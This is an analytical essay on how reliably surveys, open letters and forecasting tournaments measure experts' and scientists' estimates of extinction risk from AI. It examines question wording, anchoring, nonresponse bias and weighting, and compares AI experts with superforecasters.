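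Because everyone signs the same text, a signature doesn't show how the signatories' views differ. It also records a person's position at only one time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett died in April 2024, but his name was still on the CAIS list that October. A living signatory could have become much more or less worried since 2023 without the list changing.

I think the signatures of eighteen physicists and astronomers are more than enough to refute the claim that only people who work on AI take extinction seriously. But signatures are very poor evidence of what most or many scientists believe, and we can't derive a probability from them.

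### Scientists who reject the warnings

Some experts have publicly rejected the warnings, but relatively few have said that a catastrophe is improbable. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the economists' statement with "You must be kidding", according to Axios. He accepted that AI might have big effects and "could have risks". He objected to asking policymakers to steer the technology "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. He was disagreeing about the role of government, so his estimate of the risk of extinction could be high or low.

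*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI, reports that virtually all critics of the 2023 letters faulted them for paying too little attention to problems that AI was already causing. Some also accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors. Four AI experts whose research the pause letter cited also expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

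Critics can reasonably accuse executives who sell AI of self-interest. The accusation has little force against an astronomer or a climate scientist, who has no AI product to protect. Among outside scientists, it applies mainly to those with ties to the industry, such as Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise the economists' statement.

In July 2023, a counter-letter organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing, declared that AI is "not an existential threat" to humanity. More than 1,370 people signed it (Fortune, 2023). The letter is closer to a statement of belief about extinction than anything in the pause letter, and it shows that not all experts who speak publicly are alarmed.

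But the letter has the same weaknesses as the warnings. The list of signatories doesn't show how many people read the letter and disagreed, and a signatory might have supported its call for high professional standards while being less certain about extinction. Because the letter came from a computing organisation, it is also weak evidence of what physicists, biologists or economists believe. Scientists in those fields who think the danger is negligible have less reason to organise a letter than those who think it is urgent, so public statements probably make outside scientists look more worried than they are.

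## How question wording moves the estimates

Surveys that ask for probabilities avoid the main weakness of signatures, but their results depend heavily on the question. Estimates should vary with the outcome described, since a million deaths are more likely than extinction. They also vary with details that should make no difference, such as whether respondents have to answer with a percentage.

### Percentages and odds

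Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific, about the chance of human extinction by 2100. It later asked the same group again in a different way. These were the median answers.

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
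| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Some accounts mistakenly compare the 1 in 30 million with the 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and a 1 in 30 million chance to fewer than 300. A government could justify very expensive precautions at 2% and hardly any at 1 in 30 million.

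The Institute changed two things at once. It asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X", and it first showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

Asking for odds and giving examples could each have lowered the answers. People mostly see percentages in settings like election forecasts, where 5% is small, and odds in settings like lotteries, where 1 in a million is normal. The examples gave respondents a sense of scale, but may also have led them to think the researchers expected tiny answers. Being asked a second time could have strengthened that impression. To separate these effects, the Institute would have to randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

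Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the least likely events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. They may not have known how to judge such small chances, or they may have meant that the risk was as low as anything could be. Either way, their number depended on which examples the researchers chose.

A percentage on its own can also make a self-described optimist look like a pessimist. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she said the chance was about 15%.

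Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to about 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez could reason from lightning to stings because she knew something about how common both are. Nobody has comparable knowledge about extinction, so the odds version of the survey isn't necessarily more accurate than the percentage version.

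### Whether experts would shift as much

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the test on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement of the tournament's results, expected both groups to shift less than the public, because most of the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller shift could still be large, since a factor of only 1,000 would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 1 in 33,000.

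AI Impacts doubts that respondents behind its 5% median actually believed the chance was tiny. It argues that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which seem unlikely to be attempts to express minuscule chances. And if seeing examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, since they have had the most time to come across such examples. Their estimates are instead similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

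The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, not 0% or 1%, and it still fell sharply. The argument from long reflection is also incomplete, because people who decide early that the risk is negligible may stop thinking about it. The high answers are harder to explain away, because a researcher who enters 50% surely means that extinction is a serious possibility. A change of format would therefore probably affect the median more than it would affect the worried minority.

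Question format affects AI researchers' answers, though the direct evidence is about dates rather than risk. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in which year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the year question put the 50% point 17 years away, while answers to the probability question put it 34 years away. This factor of two is far smaller than 600,000. But a 50% chance of a new technology is much more familiar than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the experiment can't show how AI researchers would estimate the latter.

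Scientists outside machine learning probably fall between the college graduates and the tournament's experts. Physicists and epidemiologists work with small numbers every day, which should help. But most of them have spent little time on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and in that respect they are more like the graduates. A survey of chemists that asked only for percentages could easily find a median of 2%, and it would be hard to know what the chemists meant by it.

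Morris (2023) explained in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the event. If so, any survey about extinction inflates the answers just by raising the subject. To find better methods, the Institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true odds. It was also considering asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

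By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people and found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Karger warned that this might not hold up in a larger sample. Researchers can check answers about deaths from bee stings against records, but they still have to assume that a method that works for bee stings also works for extinction. Karger suggested approaching extinction gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now, when past records will be a less reliable guide.

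### Three versions of one question

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a milder test of wording effects, on the right kind of respondent. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each AI researcher one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
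| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The answers for loss of control are too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Yet its median is twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. The doubling exaggerates the effect a little, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean is only about a fifth higher, but with this many respondents a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey also had the same two medians.

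Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans *were* unable to control AI, which would warrant a higher answer. The difference of a few words doubled the median among specialists. So if economists asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, that would not show they were more worried than AI researchers who gave 5% to the broader question.

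### Assumptions and answers that must add up

Every respondent also answered the survey's best-known question, which assumes that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task and asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five outcomes. These two features should push the answer in opposite directions.

The assumption should raise the estimates of people who doubt that such machines will ever exist, and barely change those of people who are nearly certain they will.

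Having to reach a total of 100% should lower the answer for worried people. A researcher who would type 50% into an isolated box about extinction has to take those points away from four other outcomes, two of them good, and may reconsider. (For someone with no opinion it could do the reverse, since an even split gives each outcome 20%.)

In 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. The assumption should have raised the 9%, and so should the broader category, which can include disasters short of extinction. Having to divide up 100 points therefore probably led worried respondents to give lower estimates. The medians differed much less, at 5% for the divided question and 5% or 10% for the direct ones.

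But the size of this effect isn't stable. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" on the divided question was 14%, close to the 15.7% on the direct question about extinction caused by AI advances. A year later the first mean had fallen by five points and the second had barely moved. A journalist could have used the same survey to report that AI researchers were becoming less worried or that nothing had changed. Because the gap changes, there is also no standard correction for converting one kind of answer into the other.

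AI Impacts argues that the 5% finding is robust because four different questions produced similar medians. This agreement is some evidence, but each respondent answered the question about five outcomes before the one about extinction, and someone who has just entered 5% for an outcome "such as human extinction" is likely to enter something similar a few pages later. All four questions also asked for percentages, so their agreement can't rule out the kind of shift the public survey found.

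### Estimates that respondents had already seen

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Participants in the 2022 tournament received background material on each question, and the material on extinction from AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%.

The AI experts' median in the first round, before any discussion, was 6%. An expert unsure whether to write 1% or 20% could easily have settled near the number that appeared four times. Anchoring may also have lowered some estimates. One participant who gave a 22% chance suspected that others had treated the 10% in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which the material mentioned, as the highest estimate a reasonable person could hold.

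Anchoring can't fully explain the AI experts' initial estimate of 5%, because the superforecasters had the same list and began at 0.5%. If the list raised the superforecasters' estimates too, they would have started lower without it, and the list made the two groups look more alike than they were. The AI experts then lowered their estimate from 5% to 3% during the tournament. AI researchers surveyed in 2016, six years before the tournament, had already given a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

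The list makes the agreement between studies less impressive, because some of its entries came from earlier surveys of experts. When the tournament's AI experts gave answers close to those surveys, their answers were not fully independent confirmation. Any future poll of biologists or physicists who have read in the news that AI researchers put the risk at 5% would have the same problem, even if the questionnaire left the figure out.

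### How bad the event has to be

Estimates also fall sharply, as they should, when the question describes a larger disaster. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid.

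These figures are compatible. The larger event requires more than 800 million deaths, at least 16 million times the smaller event's threshold of 50, and the smaller event can also qualify through financial losses alone. Respondents most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next from military systems. Assuming it happens by 2050, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035, which implies an unconditional chance of about 31%. A headline saying that experts think an AI disaster is "more likely than not" would be accurate about the smaller event but badly wrong about the larger one. Readers can't tell from the label which is meant, because $100 billion in losses is a "major harm event" in LEAP and a catastrophic outcome in the study that MIT Sloan describes.

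The threshold can change which group seems most worried. For the smaller event, superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. In the 2022 studies of extinction from AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for the public and 3% for AI experts. The people and the years were different, but the reversal may also arise because superforecasters rely on past frequencies, and many accidents have killed 50 people while none has wiped out humanity. Scientists outside machine learning could likewise look more alarmed than AI researchers at one threshold and less alarmed at another.

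A higher threshold can also widen a disagreement. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, about twice the median superforecaster's 9%. For extinction, the experts' median was 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%.

The tournament had no questions about outcomes between these two thresholds. Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, suspected that many forecasters who answered the extinction question were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Even the highest loss in Grilo's range would leave around 800,000 people alive. If he is right, the extinction estimates partly measure the chance of a lesser disaster.

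The strongest illustration is a later project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The Institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which added cases where AI causes the population to fall by at least half and human wellbeing to drop sharply. For that question, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was more than 160 on the first question and 1.3 on the second. The Institute changed the event and the date together, so it isn't clear which mattered more, but the answers for 2100 alone give a badly misleading picture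 of what the sceptics believed.

### A checklist for comparing two figures

It helps to check whether two questions match on the event, the date, any condition, the answer format, and any examples or earlier estimates that respondents saw before interpreting the difference between their estimates. For example, people often compare AI researchers' 5% in the AI Impacts survey with superforecasters' 0.38% in the 2022 tournament.

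| Feature | AI Impacts, 2023 (100-year version) | Tournament, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive, because of AI |
| Date | Within 100 years | By 2100 |
| Condition | None | None |
| Format | Percentage, with no list of rare events | Percentage, with no list of rare events |
| Earlier estimates shown | None with the question, though the invitation linked to past surveys | Seven, four of them 5% |

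The questions have the same condition and format. The AI Impacts version covers a broader event and about 22 more years, both of which should raise its estimate. The list of earlier estimates probably raised the superforecasters' answers, if it affected them at all, so it can't explain why those answers were so low.

The tournament's AI experts answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave 3%, which allows a rough estimate of how much the wording matters. The wording would account for the drop from 5% to 3%, a factor of 1.7, and differences between the groups would account for the drop from 3% to 0.38%, a factor of about eight. So most of the thirteenfold gap remains when both groups answer the same question. This assumes that the tournament's AI experts are typical AI researchers. If they were more worried than their colleagues, typical researchers would have given less than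 3% on the tournament's question, and the wording would account for more of the gap.

Even when superforecasters and AI experts answer the same question, its format may affect them differently. Superforecasters have practice in telling 0.1% from 1%, which most AI experts lack. If experts' answers fell much further than superforecasters' when the Institute asked for odds, part of the eightfold difference would come from how the two groups use percentages.

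The same check is harder to carry out for scientists outside machine learning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how easily a survey can depart from the question it is based on. It adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard, but added a bracketed remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and replaced the blank box with ranges such as 40–60%. The paper lists both changes among the possible reasons its audience's median was so much higher than the AI researchers' 5%. A pollster who wants to compare biologists with AI researchers would do better to copy one of the existing questions word for word, including its flaws, and to ask a random half of the biologists for odds.

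## Sampling, nonresponse and self-selection

A survey that copies an existing question word for word can still mislead, because its respondents may not resemble the scientists they are supposed to represent. Differences can arise when the organisers list scientists, when they choose whom to invite, when invitees decide whether to answer, and when respondents decide whether to finish.

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws the people it invites. People who aren't on the list can't affect the result, so a frame of economists who have written about AI can't show what other economists think. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate doesn't by itself make the result unrepresentative. If 85% of chemists ignore an email because they are busy, and busy chemists hold the same views as the rest, the 15% who answer will represent chemists well. Nonresponse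 bias is the error that results when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. The answers alone can't show whether this has happened.

| Study | Sampling frame | Approached | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI publication venues | About 20,000 | 14% |
| Economic forecasts, 2025–26 | Lists of economists, AI company staff and think-tank researchers | 4,866 | 147 people (3%) |
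| Tournament experts, 2022 | None | About 500 applied and 80 took part | 39 people |

Karger and colleagues don't report a separate completion rate for economists. At most about 2,800 of their invitations went to AI company staff and think-tank researchers, so at least 2,000 or so must have gone to economists. Ninety economists finished, so their completion rate was about 4% at best.

### What 150 answers out of 1,000 can show

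Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 scientists, 150 answer, and 75 of those put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, although a newspaper would probably report that half of scientists see at least a 5% risk. The share is 7.5% if all 850 scientists who didn't answer would have said less than 5%, and 92.5% if they would all have said 5% or more, which would bring the total to 925. The gap between these limits is 85 percentage points, the same as the share who didn't answer.

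Inviting more people doesn't bring the limits closer together unless a larger share of them respond. If 10,000 people are invited, 1,500 answer and 750 of those are worried, the share of all invitees who are worried could still be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

To say anything more precise, the pollster has to assume something about how opinions affect the decision to answer. Suppose worried scientists are twice as likely to answer as the others. If W is the number of worried scientists, U the number of others, and r the response rate among the others, then

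2r × W = 75 and r × U = 75

The two products are equal, so U must be twice W. Since U and W add up to 1,000, about 333 scientists are worried, or one third instead of one half. The response rates would be 22.5% for the worried and 11.25% for the rest, and no one could detect the difference from the 150 answers. If the unworried were instead twice as likely to answer, the true share of worried scientists would be two thirds.

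Dividing the ratio of worried to unworried respondents by how many times more likely the worried are to answer gives the ratio among everyone invited. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Because the response rate was 15%, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 6% to 91%. If researchers with such views were twice as likely as others to answer, it would be about 23%.

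### Small groups

Even when everyone answers, a small group can be unrepresentative by chance. The 2022 tournament had 14 nuclear experts. If they had been a random sample of all nuclear specialists, each would have had a 50% chance of answering below the profession's median.

The fourth-lowest of the 14 answers would be above the profession's median only if three or fewer of the 14 fell below it. This is as likely as getting three or fewer heads in 14 coin tosses, a chance of (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) ÷ 16,384, or 2.9%. By symmetry, the eleventh-lowest answer would be below the median equally often. The range from the fourth to the eleventh answer would therefore contain the profession's median about 94% of the time. The same calculation works for larger groups.

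| Random sample | Answers that bracket the population median about 94% of the time |
|---|---|
| 14 | 4th and 11th |
| 29 | 10th and 20th |
| 100 | 41st and 60th |
| 1,000 | 470th and 531st |

The uncertainty range for the median spans more than half of all the answers with 14 respondents and a fifth with 100. A useful median for chemists would therefore require answers from at least about 100 of them, and as many from every other field.

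A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results noted that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of each group's 95% interval was only two to five times the lower end. Another reader suggested that the intervals were this narrow because forecasters round their answers, so many of them give the same few numbers near the median. Whatever the reason, such an interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it would be just as narrow if every expert in the group had joined because they were frightened.

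### Who joined the 2022 tournament

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament's experts were "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project, and that his team did not claim they represented experts in the United States or the world. The team also relied on its professional contacts to pass on the invitation. It aimed to recruit experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, and so ended up with more specialists in AI than in climate. Any median for all experts therefore leans towards the views of AI specialists, which probably raises it on questions about AI.

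A recruitment notice for the tournament on a discussion site for effective altruists sought people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The application form began with questions about their views on existential risk. There is no sign that the organisers selected applicants by their answers, but a nuclear engineer who finds talk of human extinction far-fetched had little reason to apply. Open recruitment therefore probably raised the experts' estimates. According to the tournament's working paper, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

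About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. This too probably raised the experts' estimates of AI risk, since the movement has done a lot to spread concern about it. Whether the meetups made people worried or attracted people who already were, the sample contains far more worried attendees than a university department would.

In the worst case, the overrepresentation of effective altruists could account for the whole gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. Suppose that 42% of the 29 AI experts who answered the question about 2100, or 12 people, had been to an effective altruism meetup, and that all 12 gave answers above the group's median of 3%. Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers. All but two of the 29 answered roughly one in a thousand or more, so the new median would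 be at least about 0.1% and could be lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. This case is extreme, because some of the 12 must surely have given low answers.

The nuclear forecasts give reason to doubt that the experts were simply repeating the views of the effective altruism movement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%. Toby Ord, a leading figure in the movement, had put the chance of any existential catastrophe from nuclear war, including extinction, at 0.1% over a similar period.

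A commenter in the same discussion suspected that the experts who joined the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Long forecasting tournaments are normal for superforecasters, but joining one is an odd choice for a biologist or an AI researcher with a full-time job. Experts who did so might also be readier to accept that AI could kill everyone. If so, self-selection raised the experts' estimates more than the superforecasters' and exaggerated the difference between them. This remains a guess, because nobody measured the participants' personalities. It applies especially to experts outside AI, since a specialist in climate or disease who volunteers for months of questions that include AI has shown an interest that most colleagues lack.

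Dropout is harder to interpret. The commenter's dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, match the 39 of 80 experts and 72 of 89 superforecasters who completed all four stages. The data include answers from 163 people to the question about AI extinction by 2100, but only 111 finished, so early forecasts from many who left must still be included. If the results had excluded the half of the experts who dropped out, the medians might reflect little more than the views of people with the stamina to finish.

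Dropout could still affect the medians in two ways. First, the AI experts' median fell during the tournament, and experts who left early could not revise their estimates later. If they would have lowered them as the others did, their old answers kept the final median too high. Second, an analysis limited to people who stayed would probably also give a lower median. In both groups, the participants who completed the post-tournament survey had a lower median than the full group. This suggests that more worried participants were somewhat more likely to drop out, although the differences are small and the groups being compared overlap.

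The participants who explained in the comments why their effort declined did not mention their opinions about risk. One said that everything took longer than expected and that they lost motivation. Another kept going out of commitment, a belief in forecasting and the prospect of being paid. If most of those who left were tired or busy, dropout biased the results less than one might expect from the 51% figure, and less than the choice to volunteer did.

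### How far AI Impacts' defence reaches

Critics have often suggested that AI Impacts' 5% median comes from worried researchers who were eager to take the survey. AI Impacts' lengthy reply is convincing on dropout. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

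People who never started the survey could have affected the median. If the 45th percentile is 5%, at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. By the rule above, the true median could be below 5% if researchers who would answer 5% or more were over 1.22 times (55/45) as likely to take part as the others. Response rates of about 16.5% and 13.5%, respectively, would be enough. The actual share may be higher than 55%, which would require a larger difference, but the 5% median is not very robust to nonresponse.

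AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that opinions affected participation even that much. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 the team tried different logos and affiliations on its invitations, including those of organisations known for concern about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though it says this was not a careful experiment.

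The team also compared respondents with nonrespondents on characteristics it could look up. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the population, which limited the effect on the results. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Their underrepresentation should have made the survey's result slightly too low.

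The best evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Campaigners and safety researchers can't have produced that figure, because hardly any of them would be in this group. But the comparison still includes only people who answered. A researcher who has never thought about the subject and finds it tiresome might delete an email about "the future of AI progress", while an equally uninformed but more curious colleague opens it. AI Impacts can't know how the first researcher would have answered.

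There is almost no direct evidence about people who refuse to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link to explain their decision, and only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences such as support for slowing AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts infers that opinions could account for something like 10% of refusals, but considers even this unlikely and says the effect would be small.

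The claim is just about right if 10% of nonrespondents were opinionated refusers, who would then make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 55% to 50.3% and the median would not change. At two in 12, the rate among the actual replies, the share would be about 47% and the median would fall below 5%. Twelve replies are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth. Even if they were a random sample of nonrespondents, the true rate could be anything from about 2% to 48%.

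AI Impacts also notes that its 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This fairly answers the criticism that 15% is unusually low, but the answers of the other 85% are still unknown. Taken together, AI Impacts' arguments make it very unlikely that a handful of activists produced the 5% median. The true figure could still be 2% or 3%, and a separate survey of a similar group in 2019 found 2% for extremely bad outcomes.

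None of these checks applies to scientists in other fields. An email about AI progress concerns a machine-learning researcher's own job but not a geologist's, so the geologists who open it are more likely to have a special interest in the subject, whether they are enthusiastic or worried about it.

### Reweighting the economists

Researchers can partly correct for nonresponse bias if they know something about the people who didn't answer. Karger and colleagues used public information to compare all the economists they had invited with those who responded. Young Europeans were heavily overrepresented among respondents. Of the respondents, 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55% of those invited.

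The team therefore gave each respondent a weight. Weighting by experience alone would have made each economist with more than 20 years of experience count about 2.2 times as much as before (57 ÷ 26). Adjusting for continent as well produced larger differences. The economist with the largest weight counted 13 times as much as the one with the smallest, and made up about 6% of the total instead of 1.4%.

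| Economists' median forecast | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth to 2030 and to 2050 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth to 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 | 60% | 58.3% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 58% | 55% |

Karger and colleagues describe the effect of reweighting on their results as minimal in one place and as moderate to large for labour force forecasts in another. The second description is more accurate for the forecasts that assume rapid progress. Reweighting increased the forecast fall in labour force participation, which starts at 62.6%, from 4.6 percentage points to 7.6. It also widened the gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts for 2050 from 1.3 points to 1.8. The team did not reweight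 the AI experts, whose sample was smaller, so some of the difference between the two groups comes from treating them differently. All these changes are well within the forecasters' own ranges of uncertainty.

Weighting can correct only for the characteristics it uses. About 26% of the economists in the frame had more than 10,000 citations, compared with 10% of respondents, but the sample was too small to adjust for this too. More importantly, the method assumes that senior American economists who answered think like those who didn't. If they answered because AI excites or frightens them, giving them more weight could make the result worse. Weighting a poll about extinction in a similar way would have the same weakness, and opinions about extinction probably depend more on interest in the subject than on age and continent.

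### People who refuse and people who volunteer

Sceptics sometimes decline a survey because they dislike its questions. The clearest known case is Thomas Dietterich, who read the AI Impacts survey and chose not to take it. Some scientists also think nobody can sensibly assign a probability to an unprecedented event. If most people who decline for these reasons consider the danger negligible, their absence makes the published median too high.

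Respondents who refuse to give a probability don't necessarily think it is zero, though. Suppose a survey asks 100 chemists about extinction, and 70 give a probability while 30 say that no number would mean anything. If all 30 privately dismiss the risk, the typical chemist's view is close to the 20th-lowest of the 70 answers rather than the middle one. If the 30 think that extinction is quite possible but impossible to quantify, the middle answer may be too low. Readers can't tell which case holds if the survey records only the 70 numbers.

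In polls that readers find on their own, the scientists who respond are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, which may be why so many respondents to *Nature*'s 2023 poll worked on AI themselves. This self-selection could bias results in either direction. Enthusiasts who use AI every day may make scientists look less worried than they are, but people who dread AI have just as much reason to respond and may have the opposite effect. Surveys of an AI company's own customers may also understate worry, because they omit everyone who refuses to use its product.

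If enthusiasts and worriers are both more likely to volunteer, the indifferent majority makes up a smaller share of respondents, which affects the mean more than the median. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, 20 put the risk of extinction at zero, 60 at 1% and 20 at 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 4.6%. If the two extreme groups are twice as likely to respond as the middle one, the median among respondents is still 1%, but the mean rises to 6.1%. Reporting that mean would overstate the danger scientists see, even though enthusiasts and worriers were equally likely to respond.

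### A better survey

A survey of scientists outside machine learning could avoid many of these problems at moderate cost. The organisers would use a database of recent papers to list scientists in, say, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and climate science, remove those who work on AI, and choose people at random within each field. The invitation would describe a short survey about the long-term future, with AI as one topic among several, so that interest in AI had less influence on who opened it.

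A survey of scientists outside machine learning would have to be short, because a random sample is of little use if the task drives away typical respondents. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed putting academics who don't work on existential risk through the same tournament as the experts, but predicted that those who agreed to months of debate would again be unusually open-minded, and so likely to give high estimates. Five minutes would be enough for one question about AI, placed near the start in case people quit partway. Respondents who didn't want to give a probability could say so, and then choose whether they thought the event more or less likely than 1%.

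Most of a survey's budget should go on persuading reluctant people to take part. AI Impacts says it paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each, roughly $100,000 in total. The same sum would pay 500 scientists $200 each, or 100 in each of five fields. If 40% of invitees accepted, this would require inviting only 250 people per field.

Payments could also help to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose the organisers randomly offer $50 to 1,000 scientists and $200 to another 1,000. In the first group, 150 answer, and 75 of them put the risk at 5% or more. In the second, 400 answer, and 160 of them do. If 150 similar people in the second group would have answered for $50, then only 85 of the other 250, or 34%, put the risk that high, compared with half of those who would answer for $50. Reluctant scientists would then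 appear to be less worried than eager ones, and the 600 who still hadn't answered might be less worried again. If the share had stayed at half, there would be much less reason to suspect a bias.

The higher response rate would also narrow the limits on the true share, from between 7.5% and 92.5% to between 16% and 76%. That range is still very wide, so the organisers should telephone a random 100 of the remaining 600 scientists and ask them the single question about AI. Seventy answers would reveal more about the scientists who did not respond than thousands of extra replies from willing participants.

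## Why the groups disagree and whether track records can settle it

Anyone who uses these estimates in a calculation has to choose between them. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific research against the dangers of the technologies it makes possible. Many of its results depend on whether Clancy uses the forecasts of the experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that researchers try both sets of forecasts and be less confident if the answer changes. This is sensible, but a government that has to act anyway still needs a reason to favor one group, and a better record of past forecasts would be an obvious one.

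### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

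On AI, however, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
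| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

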